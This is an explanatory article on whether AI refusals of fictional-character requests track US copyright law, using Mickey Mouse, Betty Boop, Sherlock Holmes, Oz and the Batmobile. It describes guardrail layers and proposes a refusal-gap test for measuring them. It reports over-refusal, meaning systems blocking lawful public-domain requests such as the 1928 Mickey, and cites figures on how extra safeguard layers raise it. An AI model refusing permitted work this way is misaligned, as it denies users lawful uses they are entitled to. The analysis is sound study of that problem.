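# Do AI refusals follow copyright law or famous brand names? The case of partly public-domain characters

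## Copyright in characters and how AI systems refuse

AI image generators and chatbots often refuse requests for well-known fictional characters and tend to cite copyright or third-party content. For some characters, that reason is correct for one version but not another. In the United States, for example, anyone may draw Mickey Mouse as he looked in 1928, because the copyright in *Steamboat Willie*, his first screen release, expired at the end of 2023. *Disney's dominance of copyright law prevails* (Dalton, 2023) describes this version as a rat-like boat captain who doesn't speak. Disney still holds copyright in later versions, which share the same name.

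The prompt supplies only the year. To judge the request, the system also needs to know which features Mickey had in 1928, today's date and which country's law applies. In *Mickey, Disney, and the Public Domain*, the Duke University law professor Jennifer Jenkins noted that *Steamboat Willie* appears to be free in some countries and still under copyright in others. A model whose training data stops before 2024 learned that Mickey was under copyright, which was true when people wrote it. A system that accepts the request can still draw the modern Mickey by mistake, since he presumably appears far more often in its training data.

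A proxy for legal status, such as a famous name or a large corporate owner, is much easier to react to than the status itself. Most of today's film and game heroes are under copyright, so a filter built on fame would often be right. It would make mistakes with characters whose early versions are in the public domain. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported that OpenAI's video app Sora 2 was refusing requests for Steamboat Willie and Dracula within about a week of its launch.

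### What copyright covers in a character

Copyright gives the owner of an original work control over copying it and over making derivative works, which are new works based on it, such as a film of a novel or another cartoon with the same hero. It protects the author's expression, meaning the particular words, drawings and combinations of traits the author came up with, but not the underlying ideas. Names, titles and very short phrases standing alone are also unprotected, according to LLRX's *January 1, 2026 is Public Domain Day* (2025), a guide to US law from Duke's Center for the Study of the Public Domain. Copyright has therefore never covered the bare words "Mickey Mouse", so an AI filter that searches for them is searching for something copyright doesn't protect.

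When a work's copyright ends, the work enters the public domain and anyone may use it, including its characters as they appear in that work. Later works about the same characters keep their own copyrights, but only in their added expression, meaning the original features each one contributed. US courts applied this division in disputes over Sherlock Holmes and *The Wizard of Oz*. This division produces split characters, with some elements free to use and others still under copyright.

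Betty Boop became partly public-domain on 1 January 2026. In the 1930 cartoon *Dizzy Dishes* she already has the flapper look, the kiss-curls and the "Boop Oop A Doop", along with dog's ears, because Fleischer Studios designed her as a girlfriend for a dog. Later cartoons gave her human ears. According to the LLRX guide, that change is too trivial to earn a copyright, so an artist may use either pair. A plot or a new companion from a later cartoon that is still under copyright would be protected. Mickey's red shorts, which came after 1928, are a closer case. According to the guide, one bright colour on a garment is too little for copyright, though reasonable people could disagree about where the line falls.

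Copyright status applies to each feature of a character rather than to the character as a whole. Whether a feature is protected or free to use depends on the country and the date.

### The 95-year term and its exceptions

The full US copyright term for older published works is 95 years. Under the statute, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Duration of Copyright*, the term starts on the date the owner first secured the copyright and runs to the end of its final calendar year. Works therefore enter the public domain on 1 January of the 96th year after publication, which was 2024 for works published in 1928 and 2026 for those published in 1930. More works have entered the public domain every year since 2019, when a 20-year halt caused by Congress extending the term ended, according to Fortune's *Betty Boop and Blondie join Mickey Mouse and Winnie the Pooh* (2026). Newer works that employees make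 for a company are protected for 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first.

The publication year alone doesn't always determine whether a work is still under copyright. In the United States, works from before 1964 lost their copyright after 28 years unless the owner renewed it. Grant Wood's painting *American Gothic*, from the same year as Betty Boop, wasn't renewed and has been free since 1958. Many other countries count the term from the author's death. Somerset Maugham's novel *Cakes and Ale* (1930) is free in the United States from 2026, but Maugham died in 1965, so it stays under copyright until 2036 in countries that protect works for 70 years after the author's death.

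### How trademark differs

A trademark is a word, logo or picture that tells buyers where a product comes from. It can last as long as the owner keeps using it in trade, so it often outlives the copyright in the same character. It is narrower than copyright because the owner can stop only uses likely to confuse buyers about who made or sponsored a product. Fleischer Studios has trademarks in Betty Boop's name and image for goods including clothing, dolls and drinking glasses, so it could object to someone else's line of Betty Boop dolls. On LLRX's reading, it could not stop a new comic that uses the 1930 Betty and makes clear who published it. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the US Supreme Court refused to let trademark law create "a species of mutant copyright law" that would block the use of works whose copyright has expired.

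This makes trademark a weak reason for refusing to draw a public-domain character at all. Whether buyers are confused depends on what the user later does with the picture, which an image generator normally has no information about. Calling an element "protected" by copyright also doesn't settle whether a particular use of it is unlawful, because US law permits some unlicensed uses as fair use, such as a parody that sharply transforms the original.

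### Where a refusal can arise

A guardrail is anything around a deployed model that blocks or alters requests or outputs. Guardrails are based on a written policy, the company's rules on what customers may do. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, Google's policy bars customers from infringing other people's intellectual property. Such a policy leads to no refusals until someone implements it in software or training, and a rule about infringement can easily become a rule about characters in the process.

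Companies can also place hidden instructions before the user's message. Opper's *Can you generate the image of Mickey Mouse*, a collection of models' answers to that question, includes an answer in which a Gemini model said yes and cited its instructions as the reason. Such an answer is some evidence of what the instructions say, but weaker evidence than their text would be.

A blocklist or a classifier may then check the prompt. A blocklist refuses any request containing certain names or phrases, while a classifier is a model that scores the request as a whole. For split characters, a classifier could in principle give weight to "as he looked in 1928", but a blocklist that only matches the name cannot. Some services rewrite the prompt instead of refusing it. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, a technical report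 from Sony AI, point out that of the five safety measures OpenAI listed for its older generator DALL·E 3, only "Prompt Transformations" mentioned intellectual property. A user whose prompt is rewritten may ask for Mickey and get a different mouse, and a count of refusals would not include that case.

A trained refusal comes from the model itself, which learned during training to decline certain kinds of requests. When a copyright expires, the company has no list to edit, so it has to train the model further or override the refusal with instructions.

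Last, another model checks the finished picture before the user sees it. This check can catch a protected character that the prompt described without naming. It can also block a lawful drawing of the 1928 Mickey for looking too much like the modern one.

OpenAI's current image generator combines several of these. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks each request before it reaches the generator, and a monitor that checks both the input text and images and the finished picture. The card reports test results by policy area, such as sexual content, hate and violence. Copyright is not one of the areas, so the card gives no figure for how often the system blocks characters it should allow or allows characters it should block.

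Over-refusal means refusing a request that the law and the policy's stated purpose would allow, and under-refusal means fulfilling one that the policy is meant to stop. Adding a layer of safeguards usually reduces under-refusal but increases over-refusal. In its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card*, OpenAI (2025) scored an image generator on prompts from outside testers who had tried to get around its safeguards, first with prompt and output filters alone and then with the chat model's own refusals added. The score for avoiding forbidden output rose from 0.955 to 0.971, while the score for not refusing acceptable requests fell from 0.941 to 0.856. Over-refusal therefore more than doubled, from about 6% to about 14%. These figures cover OpenAI's content rules in general, so they are weak evidence about copyright specifically, but they illustrate how much over-refusal one more layer can add.

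### What an outsider can tell apart

Apart from any published policy, a person using an app usually has only a short message from which to guess why a request was refused. Developers who connect their own software to a model receive error codes, but these explain little. Hoag and colleagues tested eleven commercial image generators through such connections and found that a refusal came back as one general code for filtered content. The code could mean that a name was on a blocklist, that a classifier had flagged the prompt, or that a check had rejected the finished image. Google's Nano Banana instead returned "unknown". Three open-weight models, which the testers downloaded and ran on their own machines, refused nothing, which suggests that they came with no filter for this material.

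Google's documentation gives developers a finer breakdown. For Gemini image models, Google Cloud says that a refusal by the model itself usually arrives as ordinary text with the finish reason STOP, a blocked prompt comes with a "blocked reason", and a blocked picture has a finish reason such as IMAGE_SAFETY. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* lists a terminology blocklist as a separate reason for blocking a prompt. Google's Imagen image generator has a filter category called "Third-party content". A developer who receives that code learns that the request or picture triggered a rule about other people's content, but not whether the content is still under copyright.

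Testers can only infer a system's hidden instructions from its behaviour. A useful test is to send the same description with and without the character's name. If the refusals stop when the name is removed, something in the system is reacting to the name, though it could be a blocklist, a classifier or the model's training.

### A test with four cells

A tester can determine whether refusals follow the law without knowing which layer of the system produced them. Refusals track legal status if they change with a character's legal status when fame is held fixed, but don't change with fame when legal status is held fixed. Testing both conditions requires famous and obscure characters, with some of each under copyright and some in the public domain.

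| | Free in the US | Protected in the US |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Famous | Mickey Mouse, 1928 version | Superman |
| Obscure | Flip the Frog, 1930 version | Akira Yuki |

Superman's first version enters the public domain in 2034. Ub Iwerks, who had made *Steamboat Willie* with Walt Disney, created Flip the Frog after leaving the company, and Flip's 1930 cartoons have been in the public domain since January 2026. Akira Yuki is a fighter in Sega's *Virtua Fighter* games, which began in the 1990s, so a 95-year term will protect him until at least the late 2080s. The system's answer should change along a row of the table, where copyright status changes, but not down a column, where only fame changes.

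Real characters don't fit neatly into the table's categories. The 1928 Mickey is both famous and associated with Disney, so a refusal could be a reaction to either. Adding Robin Hood, who is famous, free to use and has no corporate owner, helps to separate the two. Obscurity is also hard to establish. Hoag and colleagues had a language model pick their less mainstream characters, and they concede that any character the model could name is probably not very obscure. An image generator that draws Akira Yuki on request may simply not have recognised him as anybody's character.

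Comparing responses just before and after a copyright expires is a cleaner test of the first condition. The Betty Boop of *Dizzy Dishes* was under US copyright on 31 December 2025 and entered the public domain the next day, when she was just as famous. A tester who sent the same prompt to the same system on both days would have changed almost nothing except her legal status.

### The refusal gap

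The refusal rate is the number of refused requests divided by the number sent. The refusal gap compares that rate across the two columns of the table:

refusal gap = (refused protected requests ÷ all protected requests) − (refused free requests ÷ all free requests)

A system that refused every protected request and no free one would have a gap of 100 percentage points. Near zero, refusals do not separate the two kinds of material. Suppose a tester sends an image generator 20 requests per cell and gets these results, which are invented:

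| | Free | Protected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Famous | 17 of 20 refused | 18 of 20 refused |
| Obscure | 2 of 20 refused | 3 of 20 refused |

The generator refused 21 of the 40 protected requests (52.5%) and 19 of the 40 free ones (47.5%), a refusal gap of 5 points. Chance could easily produce that difference of two refusals. When the same requests are grouped by fame, the generator refused 35 of the 40 famous ones and 5 of the 40 others, a gap of 75 points, so its refusals follow fame.

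If the tester had compared only famous protected characters with obscure free ones, such as Superman with Flip the Frog, the refusal rates would have been 90% and 10%. That 80-point gap would have looked like a good grasp of copyright law. A refusal gap can show such a grasp only when the protected and free characters are about equally famous.

The gap must also be reported with the two refusal rates used to calculate it. A generator can have a gap of zero by refusing every request, including those for the public-domain 1928 Mickey, or by refusing none, including those for Superman, who is still under copyright.

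## Sherlock Holmes and The Wizard of Oz: how US courts divide a character

A tester needs a rule for dividing a character before sorting requests into free and protected ones. The US Copyright Act doesn't list fictional characters among the things it protects, so judges worked out the rule in disputes over particular books, broadcasts and films. Most of it comes from four rulings by federal appeals courts. Each court covers one region, called a circuit, and its rulings bind only the lower courts there, but the later rulings cite the earlier ones.

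### The ten late Holmes stories

Arthur Conan Doyle published 56 short stories and four novels about Sherlock Holmes between 1887 and 1927. By the 2010s, US copyright had expired on everything he published before 1923. The copyrights on the last ten stories, published from 1923 to 1927, were due to expire between 2018 and 2022.

When Leslie Klinger co-edited an anthology of new Holmes stories by modern authors, Doyle's estate told the publisher, Random House, that it needed a licence, and Random House paid $5,000. When Klinger planned a sequel, the estate warned the next publisher, Pegasus Books, that it worked with Amazon and other booksellers to "weed out unlicensed uses of Sherlock Holmes". Pegasus then refused to publish without a licence. The name was enough to stop the book before the editors had finished it, when nobody could have checked which version of Holmes it used.

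Klinger sued for a declaratory judgment, which settles the parties' rights before anyone has infringed. He accepted that the ten late stories were under copyright and asked only for the right to use Holmes and Watson as they appear in the other fifty works.

The estate replied that "flat" characters are complete when they first appear, while "round" characters develop from story to story. It argued that Holmes and Watson were round and that Doyle finished creating them only in the last story, so each character as a whole stayed under copyright until that story's copyright expired. Under this argument, anyone could reprint the early stories, but nobody could write a new story about Holmes without permission, even one based only on those early stories.

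Judge Posner (2014), in *Leslie Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate, Ltd*, rejected this for the Seventh Circuit. He found no basis in statute or earlier cases for extending a copyright beyond its expiry. The late stories were derivative works, so their copyrights covered only what they added. Later works often fill in a character's earlier life. "The Adventure of the Veiled Lodger" was published in 1927 but is set in 1896, and three of the *Star Wars* films are prequels. Posner saw no reason why developing a character more fully in a later work should extend the expired copyright in the simpler version.

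The estate also argued that an author may need decades to perfect a character, and might not bother if rivals can copy the early version in the meantime. Posner accepted that this could happen, but thought longer protection could also discourage new work. It raises costs for later authors who have to buy a licence, and it rewards writing another story about an old character over inventing a new one. Doyle himself had been dead for 84 years, so longer protection could not encourage him to write. The estate's theory would have protected the Holmes of 1887 for a total of 135 years.

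The Conan Doyle estate's most practical argument was that no workable standard could protect the late additions to Holmes without protecting the finished character. Posner replied that if readers can tell the early Holmes from the late one, a writer can use the early version without copying the late one, and that if they can't, the late stories added nothing original to the character that copyright could protect.

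That reasoning is logical, but it leaves out cases where readers disagree about whether a trait is new. Klinger had avoided those cases by promising to take nothing original from the ten stories. The court named two late features, Holmes's new liking for dogs and Watson's second marriage, but only assumed that they were original enough for copyright. The ruling therefore settles how to divide a character but gives little guidance on disputed traits. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet wrote, "This was not a hard case," in *Prevailing copyright defendant acts as private AG, deserves fees* (2014), a comment on the court's later decision that the estate should pay Klinger's legal fees. The Supreme Court declined to hear the estate's appeal that November, according to the Free Sherlock website's timeline.

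### Amos 'n' Andy and the rule on added expression

Posner relied on an older dispute over *Amos 'n' Andy*, a radio comedy from 1928 about Black characters, written and voiced by two white men. Nobody had renewed the copyrights in the pre-1948 scripts, so those scripts were in the public domain. The broadcaster CBS owned the later radio scripts and had made a television series. In 1981 Stephen Silverman began writing a Broadway musical about the characters, and CBS refused him a licence.

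Judge Newman (1989) wrote for the Second Circuit in *Silverman v. CBS, Inc* that the copyright in a derivative work protects only "the incremental additions of originality" that its authors contributed. Silverman had copied dialogue from at least one later script, which cost him $19,403.07 in damages and legal fees, but he could still use the names, stories and characters as far as the early scripts had developed them.

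The television series was a harder question, because viewers could see what radio listeners had only heard described. The trial judge had ruled that copying the characters' television appearance would infringe, but Newman thought this gave CBS too much protection. Silverman could cast Black actors, for example, because the characters were already Black in the public-domain scripts. He could also use any other physical feature that those scripts adequately described. A feature can therefore be free to use even if a person has seen it only in a protected version, as long as an earlier public-domain work contained it.

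The court declined to list the protected elements. It admitted that an order forbidding Silverman to copy "protectable increments of expression" was not entirely satisfactory, because the phrase is a legal conclusion and he would have to work out what it covered. But it thought that trying to name every element in advance would be worse. A precise answer would have to wait for a script to compare with CBS's works. A company that wants a filter for a split character has the same problem, but needs its list before anyone has written anything.

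CBS had also relied on trademarks in the names, and the trial court had barred Silverman from using even the public-domain scripts because of them. The appeals court lifted that bar because CBS had abandoned the marks. CBS had taken the programmes off the air after civil rights organisations complained, hadn't used the marks for 21 years, and had no plans to use them again in the foreseeable future.

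### Holmes's warmth as a protected trait

In June 2020 the Doyle estate sued again, over Enola Holmes, the detective's younger sister. The novelist Nancy Springer had invented Enola for a series of six books, and Netflix was about to release a film. The Conan Doyle Estate's *Complaint for Injunction and Damages* (2020) accepted that the early Holmes was in the public domain and based its case on the rule in Klinger.

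The Holmes of the early stories is cold. In "The Greek Interpreter" Watson calls him "a brain without a heart". Doyle lost his son and his brother in the First World War. The estate argued that in the stories he wrote afterwards, Holmes became capable of friendship, could express emotion and began to respect women. Its best evidence was "The Three Garridebs" (1924), in which Holmes's eyes dim and his lips shake after a villain shoots Watson. Springer's Holmes also begins coldly and then warms to his sister, so the estate claimed that Springer had copied the late Holmes. This argument relied on separating Holmes's later warmth from his earlier character, although the estate had told the Seventh Circuit in 2014 that no workable standard could separate the late additions from the finished character.

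Copyright had already expired on four of the ten stories, including "The Three Garridebs", when the estate filed its complaint, because works from 1923 and 1924 had entered the public domain by January 2020. The estate could still sue over earlier copying, within a three-year limit, but anyone could use that scene by the time the film came out in September.

The film's makers asked the court to dismiss the case. In their motion, quoted in Techdirt's *'Enola Holmes' Producers Go In Hard On Conan Doyle Estate*, they pointed out that Watson isn't in the film and that Holmes never interacts with a dog. On the remaining trait, Holmes's warmth, their lawyers argued that it is only an idea, which copyright doesn't protect. They also argued that the trait wasn't new, giving six examples from stories already in the public domain. According to We Got This Covered's *Enola Holmes Producers Blast Lawsuit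 From Arthur Conan Doyle Estate*, the lawyers cited an 1892 story in which Holmes treats a woman with "nothing but kindness and respect".

No judge ruled on these arguments. The case settled shortly before Christmas, as the law firm Fox Rothschild reported in *Follow Up Enola Holmes Case Settles Leaves Unsolved Mysteries* (2021). The firm suggested that character owners are often wise not to press such claims too far, because they risk losing their rights altogether.

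A trait can mark a workable boundary if someone can date it and recognise it in a new work. Watson's second marriage meets both conditions fairly well. According to the complaint, it comes from a 1926 story, and it is easy to check whether a new story mentions a second wife, although a bare fact like that may still be too slight for copyright. Warmth meets neither condition well. It comes in degrees, so a patient reader can find traces of it in earlier stories, as the film's lawyers did. It is also common in life and fiction, so a novelist who makes a cold man grow fond of his sister may have got the idea from Doyle's last stories or from almost anywhere else.

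Copyright did protect the scene in "The Three Garridebs" until the end of 2019, because the wound, the shaking lips and Watson's words about them are Doyle's expression. When applying the rule, it is better to ask whether a new story copies from a particular late scene than whether its Holmes is too kind.

### Free posters of film characters

Courts divide a character shown in pictures differently from one described in prose. L. Frank Baum's novel *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* is in the public domain, but the 1939 film with Judy Garland is not. As the law professor Randal Picker explained in a 2011 commentary, people may make a new film from the book's text or sell coasters printed with its illustrations, but they may not copy the 1939 film. The studio had also issued its own pictures, whose legal status fell between that of the book and that of the film.

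Before *The Wizard of Oz* opened, the studio's parent company sent out posters, photographs and lobby cards (small posters displayed inside theatres) without the copyright notice that the law then required. Photographers and artists had made these images separately from the film footage. Decades later, a firm called AVELA took images of the characters from restored copies of the posters and lobby cards and licensed them for shirts, lunch boxes and figurines. It did the same with *Gone with the Wind* and the *Tom and Jerry* cartoons. Warner Bros., which held the copyrights in the films, sued.

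In *Warner Bros. Entertainment, Inc. v. X One X Productions* (Gruender, 2011), the Eighth Circuit first decided that the publicity pictures were in the public domain. It rejected Warner Bros.'s argument that the studio had never released them to the public because theatres had only leased the posters and had to return or destroy them. Theatres could buy handouts by the thousand, newspapers and magazines had printed the photographs, and the studio had estimated that over 90 million people would see the campaign.

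The court rejected AVELA's argument that Dorothy was in the public domain because pictures of her were. A still photograph doesn't show how a character talks, moves or behaves. At most, the pictures could release a character's look, and only if that look was distinctive and stayed the same from picture to picture. But Dorothy sometimes wears a red dress and black slippers, and the Scarecrow's costume ranges from yellow to blue to black. The colours varied because artists had coloured black-and-white photographs by hand, often choosing the colours themselves. The public domain therefore included the exact pictures but not the film characters' general appearance.

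A character must have a consistent look because the same standard applies whether someone is claiming copyright in it or arguing that it is in the public domain. If such a loose set of features were enough to put a character in the public domain, it would also be enough for an owner to claim one, and the owner of a single scarecrow character could sue almost anyone in a scarecrow costume.

The novel also limited the film's copyright, but very little in practice. The film's makers could protect only what they had added to Baum's book. But prose leaves most of a face and voice to the reader's imagination, and AVELA couldn't point to any passage in the book that already described an actor's mannerisms, expression or way of speaking.

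The court then sorted AVELA's *Oz* and *Gone with the Wind* products into three groups.

| Product | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One free picture, or part of one, printed on a shirt or lunch box | Allowed | A new surface adds nothing of the film character |
| A free picture combined with a phrase from the book or with another free picture | Infringes | The combination evokes the film character more strongly than its parts do |
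| A figurine modelled on a free picture | Infringes | The maker has to add details that the picture doesn't show |

The ruling on figurines follows easily from the rule on added expression. A front-facing picture doesn't show the length of a nose or the back of a dress, so the figurine's maker has to get these details from somewhere else. AVELA's licensees testified that they wanted figures people would recognise from the films and had relied on their own knowledge of the films to make them.

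The ruling on combinations is harder to defend. The court's example was a shirt with a public-domain picture of Dorothy and the words "There's no place like home", a line from Baum's book with one contraction added. The court assumed that both parts were in the public domain and still found infringement, because together they evoke the film's Dorothy. But reminding people of a film is not obviously the same as copying something that only the film contains, which is what Silverman requires. The advocacy group Public Knowledge complained that the decision "drastically hemmed in the scope of the public domain", and that criticism seems fair for the combined products.

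With *Tom and Jerry*, the order of publication changed the result. The poster for their first cartoon, *Puss Gets the Boot* (1940), showed a generic cat and mouse, so it put no characters in the public domain. The cartoon then established the pair under its own copyright. Every later poster lacked a copyright of its own but showed characters that an earlier film's copyright already protected. AVELA could reprint those posters, because Warner Bros. had promised not to object, but couldn't put the pictures on other products.

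The public-domain *Oz* posters are of little use for image generation, because Gruender allowed only faithful copies of them and an image generator normally makes new pictures. Any other image that people recognise as the film's Dorothy takes something from the film. A user who wants a new drawing of a public-domain Dorothy has to base it on Baum's book.

### When something counts as a character

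These disputes assume that copyright protects the character itself. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, set out a test for whether it does in a case about the Batmobile. Mark Towle built replicas of the car and sold them for about $90,000 each. He copied the versions in the 1966 *Batman* television series and the 1989 film, whose designs weren't taken directly from the comic books. He argued that DC Comics, which owned the comics, didn't own the copyright in those versions.

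Judge Ikuta (2015), in *DC Comics v. Towle*, drew a three-part test from earlier cases. It applies to characters in comic books, television and film:

1. The character generally has physical as well as conceptual qualities, so that it has a look as well as a description.
2. People can recognise it as the same character whenever it appears, because its traits stay consistent even if its appearance changes.
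3. It is especially distinctive and contains some unique elements of expression. A magician in ordinary magician's clothes fails.

The Batmobile passed because it had been Batman's crime-fighting car since 1941, almost always bat-like in shape and always full of the latest gadgets. Towle pointed out that it was an armoured tank in a 1988 comic, but the court compared this to James Bond changing from swimming trunks into a tuxedo. Because the television and film cars derived from DC's character, copying them also copied DC's work.

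James Bond illustrates how this test applies to traits. An earlier court had protected him, whichever actor played him, for a combination of traits that included cold-bloodedness, marksmanship, physical strength and a preference for martinis "shaken, not stirred". Together these traits identify Bond, but cold-bloodedness alone would describe many fictional villains. The Doyle estate's claim to Holmes's warmth was weak for the same reason.

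The court in Klinger split Holmes in two, while the court in Towle treated every version of the Batmobile as a single character. The rulings differ mostly because all the Batmobiles were still under copyright, so the Towle court did not have to divide them. When the copyright in a character's first work expires, the traits already present in that work become free to use, and these usually include the consistent ones that made the character recognisable. On a 95-year term, the comic books of 1941 and the basic bat-themed car in them become free in 2037. The "emergency bat turn", which the 1966 car performed with rockets, would stay protected only if it was new in 1966 and original enough.

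Courts have not settled how original an addition to a character must be to qualify for protection. Posner asked for "at least a tiny bit of originality", while Ikuta wrote that additions to an existing work must be "more than trivial". She also questioned whether a new version of an existing character could ever contain separately protected elements without affecting the rights in the original, but did not decide the question. If later courts adopt that doubt, owners of partly public-domain characters will have much less to protect than under Klinger.

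### Four steps for deciding a request

Someone who has to decide whether a request is free in the United States can put these rulings in order:

1. Find the source works. List the character's first appearance and any later works that the request draws on, and check which are still under copyright. This is mostly a matter of looking things up, although the Oz posters needed a judge to decide whether the studio had really published them.
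2. Date each feature by finding the first work that contains it. A wedding is easy to date, but a mood needs judgement.
3. Ask whether each feature from a protected work is original expression, as opposed to an idea, a stock element or a trivial change. This always needs judgement.
4. Compare the finished output with the protected features that remain. This needs judgement too, and it can't happen before there is an output.

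Judges don't agree on how to carry out the last step. Morgan Lewis' *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026) explains that courts in the Ninth Circuit ask whether the protectable elements are objectively similar and whether an ordinary observer would find the works alike in their "total concept and feel". Many other circuits first filter out whatever copyright doesn't protect and compare only the rest. Filtering suits partly public-domain characters far better, because the free and protected versions usually have much the same overall feel. In the Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), a photographer's case against the tattoo artist Kat Von D, two of the circuit's judges criticised the "total concept and feel" test, and one called it "standardless".

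Suppose that in December 2026 a user asks a chatbot for a scene in which a shaken Sherlock Holmes tends the wounded Watson while Holmes's younger sister Enola keeps watch. Enola comes from Springer's novels and the rest from Doyle's stories. Holmes and Watson first appeared in 1887, and Holmes's concern for a wounded Watson appeared by 1924. All of Doyle's Holmes stories have been in the public domain in the United States since January 2023, so these features need no further analysis. In 2014, Holmes's concern for the wounded Watson would still have required the third and fourth steps.

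Enola first appeared in 2006, and her copyright lasts for decades more. Copyright doesn't protect the idea of a younger sister or the name alone, but Enola as Springer developed her is probably distinctive enough to protect, though this is a judgement. A story takes almost nothing from Springer if its Enola only stands by the door and says little, but it takes a good deal if she has the personality and history from the novels. A filter that reacted to the most famous name in this request would flag Sherlock Holmes, who is in the public domain, and might miss Enola.

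Suppose a user asks an image generator for Dorothy on the yellow brick road in a blue gingham dress and ruby slippers. The road and a blue-and-white checked gingham dress are both in Baum's 1900 book, but Dorothy's magic shoes there are silver. The ruby slippers come from the film, which stays under copyright until the end of 2034.

Whether red shoes are original enough to protect is a close judgement. The LLRX guide's view of Mickey Mouse's red shorts suggests that the shoes are not. But Gruender suggested in a footnote that even printing a public-domain picture of Dorothy on a ruby slipper might infringe, because the slipper itself evokes the film character. A cautious decision-maker would ask the user to change the shoes to silver.

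Every feature in the prompt would then come from the book. As with the 1928 Mickey, the generator may still draw the better-known version, with Judy Garland's face, hairstyle and costume. Under the Eighth Circuit's ruling, that picture would probably infringe, even though the user asked only for things that Baum wrote in 1900.

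## Mickey Mouse, Winnie-the-Pooh and Dracula: what is free and what is protected

To sort requests for Mickey Mouse into free and protected ones, a tester has to know when each of the character's features first appeared. This is easier for Mickey than for Sherlock Holmes because Mickey's early cartoons are well documented. In the United States, 24 of them are now in the public domain: three from 1928, twelve from 1929 and nine from 1930. Another year's cartoons have entered the public domain each January since 2024, adding to the version of Mickey that is free to use.

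### Mickey's features by date

| Feature | First known appearance | Free in the US |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The basic mouse, with round ears and bare hands | *Steamboat Willie* and two other cartoons, 1928 | Since January 2024 |
| White gloves | *The Opry House*, 1929, and possibly earlier still pictures | Since January 2025 at the latest |
| Speech | *The Karnival Kid*, 1929 | Since January 2025 |
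| A pet dog called Rover, later renamed Pluto | *The Picnic*, 1930 | Since January 2026 |
| Red shorts | Disputed | Probably free already |
| Pear-shaped body | Late 1930s | Mid-2030s |

*The Opry House is Released*, from Disney's official fan club D23, describes that film as the first cartoon in which Mickey wears gloves. Laughing Place's *19 Classic Disney Shorts Enter Public Domain as Calendar Year 2025 Begins* (2025), however, mentions earlier posters and title cards that show him wearing them. A cartoonist in Boing Boing's *Mickey Mouse's red shorts have entered the public domain* (2024) felt free to draw the gloves because they appear on the title card of *Steamboat Willie*. If that card dates from the film's first release, the gloves entered the public domain a year earlier than the cartoons alone would suggest.

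Mickey laughed, squeaked and cried in his first films but didn't speak until his ninth, according to D23's *Discover the Secret Behind Mickey Mouse's First Words*. *Public Domain Day 2025*, by Jenkins and Boyle, gives those words as "Hot dogs! Hot dogs!" His high-pitched voice is harder to date. The LLRX guide lists it among the later traits, but Walt Disney took over the part soon after *The Karnival Kid*, so the falsetto may come from a film that is now in the public domain. According to the guide, copyright probably couldn't cover the voice anyway, since real mice squeak.

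People began arguing about Mickey's colours as soon as *Steamboat Willie* entered the public domain. The 1928 cartoons are black and white, and the LLRX guide dates his red shorts to later works still under copyright. But Boing Boing reported that the AI researcher Alexander Doria had found a colour poster, said to be from 1928, on which Mickey wears red shorts and yellow gloves. If Disney published the poster that year, anyone may use what it shows. Under the Second Circuit's reasoning about *Amos 'n' Andy*, it wouldn't matter that most people know the red shorts from later cartoons. If the date is wrong, the shorts may still be too trivial for copyright, so they are probably free either way.

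The body shape is much more likely to count as added expression. The first Mickey was built from circles. The animator Fred Moore later gave him a pear-shaped body, and Walt Disney reportedly told Moore "that's the way I want Mickey to be drawn from now on", according to a history of the character in the digital library SolarSPELL. A request for Mickey in gloves and red shorts may therefore be lawful, but the resulting picture may not be if it shows Moore's redesign.

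Parts of a single cartoon can also enter the public domain in different years. Disney showed a silent version of *Plane Crazy* in 1928 and released it with sound in 1929, so the pictures became free in 2024 and the soundtrack in 2025.

### Later stories that are already free

A later work can enter the public domain before an earlier one if its owner failed to renew the copyright. According to LLRX, more than a thousand Mickey comic strips from 1930 to 1935 appear to be in the public domain for this reason. Only the material new to those strips became free, because anything borrowed from an earlier work stayed under that work's copyright.

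In the 1934 strip *Rumplewatt the Giant*, a giant steals a golden goose from a village of gnomes, and a butterfly turns into Princess Minnie. These ideas seem to have been new, so an artist or the user of an image generator can probably copy the way the strip tells them. In another scene, Mickey hides among sugar cubes and ends up in the giant's coffee. That scene comes from the cartoon *Giantland* (1933), so they would have to wait to copy it until the cartoon's copyright expires at the end of 2028.

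Popeye, a better-known case, first appeared in 1929 and entered the US public domain in 2025, but he didn't get his strength from spinach until a 1931 strip. Jenkins and Boyle at first thought the spinach was still under copyright. They then searched two catalogues of renewals under Popeye's name, the strip's title, the artist and the owner, and found no renewal for the 1931 strip. If they are right, the spinach entered the public domain decades before Popeye himself did. A missing record isn't conclusive, but it seems unlikely that all of those searches would miss a renewal.

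### How a correct rule goes out of date

Saying in June 2024 that the gloved Mickey was still under copyright would have matched the usual reading of the film dates, but been out of date by January 2025, when the 1929 cartoons entered the public domain.

He, Huang and colleagues (2024) included Mickey among the copyrighted characters in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, a study of image and video generators. They used a model to check whether each picture showed the target character. This works well enough for Batman or Mario, since no version of either is in the public domain yet. But a picture of the 1928 Mickey would probably have counted as a copyright problem, although that version had been free since January 2024.

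A rule that a model learns in training can also go out of date. Suppose that in mid-2024 a company trained a chatbot to help with the bare-handed Mickey and refuse the gloved one. From 1 January 2025, when the films of 1929 entered the public domain, the chatbot would have refused lawful requests. If the company then updated the rule to cover those films, it would have had to update it again in 2026.

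Nearly all of these errors are over-refusals, because copyrights expire every January while an old rule stays the same, and works rarely regain protection. The one large exception in recent decades came in 1996, when the United States restored copyright in many foreign works that had entered its public domain because their owners hadn't followed American formalities. A model trained before such a change would produce works that had since regained protection.

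Teaching a model publication dates would be safer than teaching it which features are protected. The 1929 release date of *The Opry House* won't change, but "the gloves are protected" stopped being true at the end of 2024. For older works with the full US term, a model given today's date can add 96 to the year of publication to find when it can allow a character. It would then allow the first versions of Goofy in 2028, Donald Duck in 2030 and Batman in 2035 without further training. It would still get Popeye's spinach wrong, because the sum gives 2027 and doesn't account for the copyright not being renewed.

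### Five more split characters

Many other characters have a public-domain source and a better-known version that belongs to a company. The dates below are for the United States unless the table lists another place.

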